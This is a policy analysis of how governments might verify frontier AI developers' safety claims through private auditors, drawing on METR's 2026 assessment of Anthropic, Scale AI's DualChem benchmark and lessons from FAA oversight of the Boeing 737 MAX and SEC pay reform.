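Governments might not need to match developers' technical capacity if independent experts outside government could examine the developers. Officials would then judge the examiners' work, which should take fewer people than testing every model. Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for this arrangement. They want third-party auditors, which are private or non-profit bodies independent of the developer, to verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both jobs require secure access to information the developer doesn't publish, so testing a model through an ordinary customer account would not count as an audit.

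Proponents of private auditing give two reasons for not relying mainly on government. Most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and to adapt as models change. Governments also already regulate, enforce the rules and set national security policy, so private auditors would keep any one institution from controlling all oversight of AI. Public bodies would still set minimum standards for auditors, accredit them and penalise negligent ones. Several of these proponents work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that already evaluate models, so they have an interest in governments relying on private auditors.

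### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the developer. The developer may use a different version internally, with fewer safeguards. A model that behaves well in conversation may become dangerous when it can use tools and work unattended for hours. A company may also protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, and anyone who stole them could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had checked. The auditors would therefore also look at how the developer uses its computing hardware, who decides on releases, and what staff say in interviews.

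The paper sets out four levels of audit, with very rough estimates of the cost.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could catch | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | Abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
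| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, interviews across departments | Sloppy safety work; selective reporting of results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access, power to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
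| 4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections, several independent teams, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought the second level would be practical by mid-2026, and the third by early 2027 at best. The UK institute's week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was shorter than even the first level allows for.

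Finding people who can do the work is a much bigger obstacle than money. If five developers each bought a level 2 audit every year, the total cost would start at about $5 million, half of what Congress gave the US center for 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR carried out the most thorough private examination of a developer to date. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its research. METR chose the subject because AI that greatly accelerates AI development could suddenly produce dangerous abilities, before anyone has prepared safeguards.

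METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or about 28 person-weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw material including test scores for unreleased models, the computing used in training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and documents, according to its summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it thought too sensitive and kept some subjects out of the interviews.

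METR's main measure was an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic adapted it from a public index by the research group Epoch AI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on the method, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. It added that its team still disagreed about this, although most of those on the project accepted the figure.

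METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace has doubled, then on a simple reading other causes would have raised it by only about a fifth. The guess rests partly on interviews and surveys, which METR found hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls, the company's employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because staff gave them little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company proportionally faster.

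The index also covers only tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR thought it could equally have underestimated the trend if Anthropic automates more of its research.

### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed material. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

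An official reading the public version could run public benchmarks on Anthropic's released models to see whether progress has quickened. Anthropic's safety report for one of them, Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. The official can also read the terms of the agreement and see where METR's money comes from, but cannot see the scores of unreleased models, the data on training compute or the detailed grounds for the 80%.

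METR also reported finding no evidence of a serious bottleneck in computing, data or ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months. This finding might matter most to a government planning for next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. METR said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

An official without technical training could not settle these matters by reading the full report. According to METR, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Anyone checking METR's judgement would need people who could interpret the evidence independently.

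In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the removals. He said that showing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would give other companies a roadmap for going faster, worsening the risks that concern METR. This is a good reason to withhold the evidence from rivals, but a weak one for withholding it from officials bound to secrecy.

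Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to request the unredacted version of METR's report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the removals make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, the committee will need somebody to interpret the report, and the UK institute's staff are an obvious choice.

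METR has criticised parts of Anthropic's risk reporting. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few responses and badly framed questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR also said the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from developers, only access and free use of their models.

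On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had also given six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools at its offices, but it kept the right to require removals, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR was still working on the assessment at the time. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, commented that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. No outsider can currently repeat the November assessment.

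### Scale AI's chemistry test

Governments can also pay or partner with companies that build tests, then run the tests themselves. Scale AI, which makes testing tools for public and private customers, signed a research agreement with the US center in February 2025. The first result came 20 months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions about chemistry with both legitimate and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

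Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the 600-question test. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The margin of error on the top score is about four points either way, which is small enough to distinguish a strong model from an average one but too large to rank the best few. Models often answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

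The government chose the subject, and Scale supplied the capacity to build the test. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's policy and government relations, said the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. But Scale had already done some of the interpretation by deciding what counts as a correct answer and which patterns to report. Officials must still decide whether a 67% score means a novice could make something dangerous. Scale wanted to study how much a model helps a novice, but accuracy on questions doesn't measure that directly. A direct measurement would compare people working with and without the model, which is the kind of study the center's draft guidance on uplift covers.

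Scale also sells to the private sector, and Meta, which develops AI models, bought a 49% stake in the company in June 2025. Fenkell stressed that models must never have seen the questions, because they learn tests that circulate widely. The value of DualChem therefore depends on how well Scale separates it from work for developers. The center's agreements could require that separation, for example by barring the people who write government tests from developers' projects. The center could also keep some questions that only its staff have seen. Its own private coding benchmark, PortBench, avoids the problem, but the center has too few engineers to write such a test for every subject.

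### Proposals to license verifiers

Several American proposals would give private auditors and certifiers a legal role. The draft Great American AI Act would require the US center to license the auditors that frontier developers must hire. Under SB 813, a California bill that stalled in 2025, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models could have used the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. Such a defence gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the least demanding certifier.

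In June 2026, OpenAI published its own plan, under which large developers would hire an independent auditor every year. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that certified assessors for this work do not exist yet. The audit would test whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but not whether that framework is adequate or whether the developer's public report is complete. Khan wants a regulator to receive an unredacted copy of the report in confidence, and someone to have the authority to settle disputes over redactions. If such a rule had existed in November, a public body would have had METR's 100 pages.

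OpenAI's plan would replace state AI laws with a federal system. Khan also warns that if Congress cancelled the state laws before the auditors and standards were ready, neither system would be working.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to accredit and supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In Britain, Byrne's committee wants a regulator, separate from the UK institute, with the power to require independent verification of safety claims, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee heard that independent evaluators currently have no guaranteed access.

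### Who pays the auditors, and who judges them

An auditor that depends on a developer's fees may go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk, citing Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals after their auditors failed to stop the fraud. They also cite the American aviation regulator's reliance on Boeing to check its own aircraft. Their remedies include disclosing financial ties, standard contracts so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. From the third level up, someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditor.

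Auditors are supposed to spread their income over many clients, but there are only about five frontier developers. A firm that audited all five for equal fees would still get a fifth of its income from each. METR avoids this problem by relying on donations, but these are better suited to funding a few assessments a year than permanent monitoring of the whole industry. A levy on developers, collected and distributed by a public body, would provide steadier funding.

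The pool of experts is also small. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the UK institute, gives technical help to the European AI Office and belongs to a consortium run by NIST. The UK institute has asked it to review the July accident. A blind spot at METR could therefore affect several governments' judgements, and an official looking for a second opinion on METR's work might find that most of the qualified people have worked with it. Waiting periods would reduce the pool further, at least at first.

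Licensing also needs officials who can recognise a bad audit, since a weak team's finding of no danger looks the same as a strong team's. To tell them apart, a licensing body would have to repeat some of the tests, or at least examine how the auditor ran them. Checking a sample of the audits of five developers this way takes far fewer people than auditing all five, but those people need nearly the same skill.

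### A government assessor for five developers

Khan raises the possibility of the government running assessments itself, without a private market. She argues that with roughly five frontier developers, this could be faster and more independent than creating a new industry of assessors. The government already has classified intelligence, weapons specialists and secure computers. It lacks access to the models, the newest testing methods and the developers' talent, but could acquire them. Her argument is strongest on secret subjects, since a private auditor can't easily test whether a model knows classified weapons designs.

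Brundage and colleagues reply that governments can't build and keep such expertise at scale or keep pace with the industry. The UK institute's recruitment of over 100 technical staff in about three years weakens this objection. Brundage and colleagues' concern about concentrated power has held up better. In June 2026 White House officials could halt the US center's public reports with an instruction, but they could not have stopped METR from publishing in November. Anthropic could remove the evidence for METR's conclusions but could not stop METR from publishing them.

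Neither private nor public assessors are clearly faster. METR needed 11 weeks, even with the company's cooperation and people who already knew the subject, while the US center has gone months without a permanent director. Under OpenAI's plan, the center would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but developers could release their models anyway if it missed a deadline.

The government could run the classified tests, and private auditors could check companies' records and decisions, which requires long periods on site. Congress would have to give the auditors a right to enter the companies and require them to send their full reports to the US center, which would need more staff to read them.

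## How aviation and securities regulators coped with better-informed companies

Aviation and finance regulators have for decades overseen companies that have more specialists and pay them better. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) coped by letting manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, got permission in 2002 to pay its staff above the normal federal scale. The FAA later approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people, and the SEC examined Bernard Madoff's investment business several times without noticing that it was a fraud.

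### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

A manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until the FAA has certified the design. The FAA can legally delegate parts of that work to qualified private individuals, and has done so for more than 50 years. These delegates check drawings, analyses and test results on the agency's behalf, while the manufacturer pays their salaries. Most other countries' aviation authorities do the same.

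Before 2005 the FAA appointed delegates one by one, and each dealt regularly with an FAA contact. It then began authorising whole companies, so Boeing chose and managed its own delegates, who communicated with the agency's engineers through managers. The change saved the FAA time, but *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's Democratic staff, found that it also led delegates to tell the agency much less.

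By 2019 about 1,500 Boeing employees were doing certification work that the FAA had delegated to the company. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which the FAA commissioned from its own experts, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Twenty-four of the staff were engineers, and only six of those were senior. Each engineer therefore oversaw more than 60 delegates, in addition to doing the certification work the FAA had kept. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, some of whom were new and had little certification experience.

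The FAA also delegated more as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on the system that later caused the crashes, but then delegated those too.

### How the FAA missed the danger in MCAS

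The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

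Boeing first designed MCAS for a military tanker and for high-speed manoeuvres. During flight tests of the MAX, it extended the software to low speeds but didn't update the safety assessment, because its engineers considered high speed the critical case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any later version of the software, including the one the FAA certified.

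The safety case also depended on pilots reacting quickly. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds if the tail surface began to move by itself. To show that the aircraft stayed controllable, it tested the surface 0.6 degrees out of position, equal to three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees a second. MCAS moved the surface at 0.27 degrees a second, so in a little over nine seconds it could reach its limit of 2.5 degrees for one activation, about four times what Boeing had demonstrated. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Several delegates knew about this result but did not tell the FAA, and no rule required them to.

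Boeing had also analysed sensor failures by taking the worst combination it could think of, with one sensor not working and the other giving wrong readings. It had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not repeat the analysis after adding MCAS. As a result, the analysis did not show what a single faulty sensor could now do. AI evaluators can make the same mistake if they test one extreme scenario and assume it covers milder ones.

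Boeing influenced what the FAA could notice. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training, and a delegate approved describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis too late for the agency to influence the design.

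Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had changed, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), but Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the change. The agency's engineers did not ask detailed questions about MCAS until January 2019, more than two months after the first crash, according to Gates's *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* (2021).

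### Too few experts, or experts nobody heeded

The international reviewers thought delegation itself was safe if the agency stays properly involved. They believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. This can't be verified, but it is plausible because the flaw was simple. An engineer who knew that one sensor could trigger the software repeatedly would have had an obvious reason to ask what would happen if that sensor failed.

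A committee appointed by the transportation secretary took a milder view. It asked a range of experts whether certifying the MAX as a new aircraft, rather than as a variant of one first approved in 1967, would have brought closer scrutiny or a safer result, and all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the older rules let Boeing leave out some modern alerts for pilots.

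In a survey that the FAA commissioned in 2019 and 2020, one employee who felt outmatched compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons", and 54% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought the FAA delegated inappropriately. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

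In other cases the FAA had the expertise but didn't use it, and hiring more engineers would not have helped if managers still ignored them. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that senior FAA managers had overruled the agency's specialists to suit Boeing, once on the MAX's rudder cables and once on the 787's protection against lightning. A whistleblower told the Senate Commerce Committee that an FAA engineer had warned that the 787's lithium battery could cause an uncontrolled fire without a fireproof enclosure. After batteries caught fire, the FAA grounded the 787 in 2013, and Boeing had to add a steel box much like the one the engineer had wanted.

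In a 2016 Boeing survey of delegates, 39% of respondents perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. Delegates had to try to settle matters inside Boeing before contacting FAA experts.

### What the 2020 law changed

Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate, as Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must now approve each delegate a company chooses. It may not delegate the assessment of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose important information about systems like MCAS or face penalties.

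The act also authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers, inspectors and specialists in how people use machines. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide the money later. The full annual amount would have paid for only about 77 people at the Institute for Progress's estimate of staff costs at the US center. That was a sensible amount of money for an office with 24 engineers, though the FAA also had other manufacturers to oversee.

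Carrying out the law took years. In 2023 the FAA's acting head, Billy Nolen, told senators that the agency had met over 60% of the law's requirements, and senators criticised the slow pace of a workforce review, according to AVweb's *Senate Committee Interviews Nolen On FAA Safety, Certification Reform*. In September 2022 the agency had ordered companies to investigate every allegation of interference with delegates and report the results, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* page. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the scope for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against delegates.

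### What auditors have found since

In February 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General, the Transportation Department's internal watchdog, concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process for the MAX. That process had let the FAA misunderstand MCAS. The auditors doubted that the new arrangements could identify the next serious hazard, and made 14 recommendations, two of which they still list as open. One asks the FAA to update its rule on certifying changes to existing aircraft. The rule had let reviewers treat MCAS as a small addition.

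A different weakness appeared in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged those processes "not effective". By July 2026 the FAA had regained enough confidence to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, after an eight-month review described in Walsh's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (2026). Each certificate covers a single aircraft that matches an approved design, so issuing one is a narrower power than approving the design.

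Staffing is still a problem elsewhere in the agency. The office that oversees United Airlines had a third of its posts vacant, according to AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United*, and some inspectors didn't know they could ask for the airline's safety data. The Associated Press' *US audit finds gaps in the FAA's oversight of United Airlines maintenance* reported that managers told inspectors to do some checks remotely, although agency policy required postponing them. Overseeing maintenance takes different skills from certifying a design, but both depend on staff who know what information to request.

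In April 2026 the inspector general described a dispute inside the FAA over a device on the MAX's engines that had twice filled aircraft with smoke. The agency's accident investigators wanted new take-off procedures while the manufacturers worked on a permanent fix. The team with the final say refused because the change might add to pilots' workload and create new hazards. Both positions were reasonable, but the auditors found that the deciding team had not dealt with all the investigators' concerns, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue*.

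### Paying above the federal scale at the SEC

The SEC tried raising pay, the remedy that governments now discuss most for AI. GAO reported in 2001 that about a third of the agency's staff had left between 1998 and 2000. Turnover among its lawyers, accountants and examiners reached 15% in 2000, more than twice the rate for similar jobs across the government. Law firms, banks and federal bank regulators all paid far more. Congress had already exempted the bank regulators from the ordinary federal pay scale, and in January 2002 it let the SEC match their pay.

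Turnover fell afterwards, but it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to pay. The technology boom had ended, and firms were hiring fewer lawyers and accountants. The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom may also have made the work more attractive. The SEC's enforcement actions rose from 484 in fiscal year 2001 to 679 in 2003, but the scandals gave it more misconduct to pursue, and Congress sharply increased its budget. No study seems to isolate the effect of the raise. One could compare the SEC with agencies that stayed on the ordinary pay scale, though a slump in hiring at law firms would affect the SEC more than most of them.

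Even with higher pay, the SEC struggled to recruit accountants and economists quickly, because it had to hire them through the normal competitive procedure. In 2003 Congress passed a second law that let the SEC skip that procedure. The UK institute avoided this delay by getting its pay allowance and its hiring exemption within about a year of each other.

How an agency distributes pay can matter too. Kalmenovitz (2021), in *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, matched the salaries of SEC enforcement staff to the cases they worked on, and found that those with more to gain from promotion did more enforcement. But a testing body that judged its staff by the number of problems they found would reward trivial findings.

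Madoff's fraud is the best evidence of the problems that the raise left unsolved. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and carried out three examinations and two investigations. At least three of these five inquiries came after the raise. The teams were often inexperienced, and they accepted implausible answers. Madoff claimed to be trading on a huge scale. The central depository that records American share ownership could have shown that he wasn't, but nobody followed this up. The check needed little expertise, but someone had to go to a source that Madoff didn't control. Similarly, an AI evaluator should rerun a developer's test instead of accepting the score.

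### Favours for future employers, or harder work to impress them

Regulators' staff often leave for the companies they oversee, and researchers disagree about what that prospect does to them beforehand. They may go easy on a future employer. They may also work harder, because a tough and skilful official is worth more to a company that wants to survive the next inspection. Four studies test these explanations on different groups:

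- Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied US patent examiners who later joined firms that file patents.
- Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts at credit rating agencies, which are private companies but judge others as a regulator does.
- deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, from 1990 to 2007.
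- Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of American bank regulators.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | The examiner's decisions for future employers and for other firms | More patents for future employers, and for firms that might have hired the examiner |
| Cornaggia and colleagues | The analyst's rating of a company and other agencies' ratings of the same company | Inflated ratings for the future employer before the move, but not for other companies |
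| deHaan and colleagues | Cases run by lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC, and cases run by others | Tougher outcomes on average, with some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington |
| Lucca and colleagues | Departures when enforcement was strict and when it was lax | More people left when enforcement was strict |

The last two results fit the idea that officials work hard to impress future employers, but other possible explanations weaken them as evidence. Able lawyers win more cases and get more job offers, so those who left may have been tougher for reasons unrelated to the jobs. Strict enforcement makes companies want people who understand the rules, which would draw staff out of the agencies even if a few were doing favours.

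Comparing one official's decisions across several companies removes differences in ability between officials, but the company that hires the official may have had better applications or sounder finances. Researchers therefore need a measure of merit that the official didn't produce. Cornaggia and colleagues used other agencies' ratings. Tabakovic and Wollmann used later citations, which indicated that officials' leniency towards the firms that hired them had produced worse patents. They also found the effect strongest in years when firms were hiring, which the quality of the applications doesn't easily explain. Assigning cases at random would also help, because officials couldn't choose the ones that suited them.

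The studies may disagree partly because the jobs differ. A patent examiner makes many small decisions, mostly alone, and a slightly generous one attracts no attention. An SEC trial lawyer argues in public against firms that may hire her, and a weak performance would hurt her reputation. Testing AI models is closer to the lawyer's job, because someone at the UK institute who breaks a model's safeguards in a few hours has shown the skill a developer wants to hire. Favours to developers are more likely in decisions that outsiders can't see, such as which test to drop for lack of time.

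There are too few cases to run these statistics on AI evaluators, with only about five frontier developers and a few dozen evaluations a year. But two public bodies, such as the UK institute and the US center, could each test the same model before seeing the other's results, then investigate any large difference. The same comparison would be useful for checking the work of staff on short tours of duty and of licensed private auditors, who may have as much to gain from a developer's goodwill.

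### What carries over to AI

The FAA missed the MCAS flaw in Boeing's 737 MAX even though it had nearly five years between Boeing's application in June 2012 and certification in March 2017, a written design, and a company that had to show why each part met the rules. An AI developer can document how it trained a model, but it can't point to the part that produces a dangerous answer, and it may replace the model within months. An AI evaluator is therefore even less able than the FAA was to catch a problem by reading the paperwork.

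The rule that would have helped most with MCAS would be easy to apply to AI developers. They should have to tell the regulator when they change something after an assessment. Their staff should also be able to report worrying test results to the regulator directly. Neither measure needs a large public workforce, although someone at the agency must recognise which changes matter. The FAA's Boeing office had 24 engineers, while 1,500 delegates worked on its behalf. The office needed to pick the few systems that deserved its own attention rather than repeat the delegates' work, but it delegated one of those systems, MCAS, to Boeing.

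The FAA can also refuse to approve an aircraft, and it grounded the MAX for 20 months. None of the public bodies that test AI models can block a release. But the power to withhold approval helps explain why the FAA delegates work to manufacturers. Each month of delay costs the manufacturer money, so an agency with too few engineers comes under pressure to let the manufacturer do the work. A government that required approval for frontier models without first hiring people to assess them would face the same pressure, and developers release new models much more often than Boeing designs new aircraft.

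Air crashes are hard to miss, and investigators can usually recover the flight recorders. Even so, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after a second crash. After the first, the agency estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. If an AI model helps someone plan an attack, the evidence may be a few conversations on a company's servers, and the victims may never learn that AI was involved. Developers and evaluators have begun to publish accounts of their own accidents, as the UK institute did in 2026, but they choose which ones to report, which airlines can't do with crashes.
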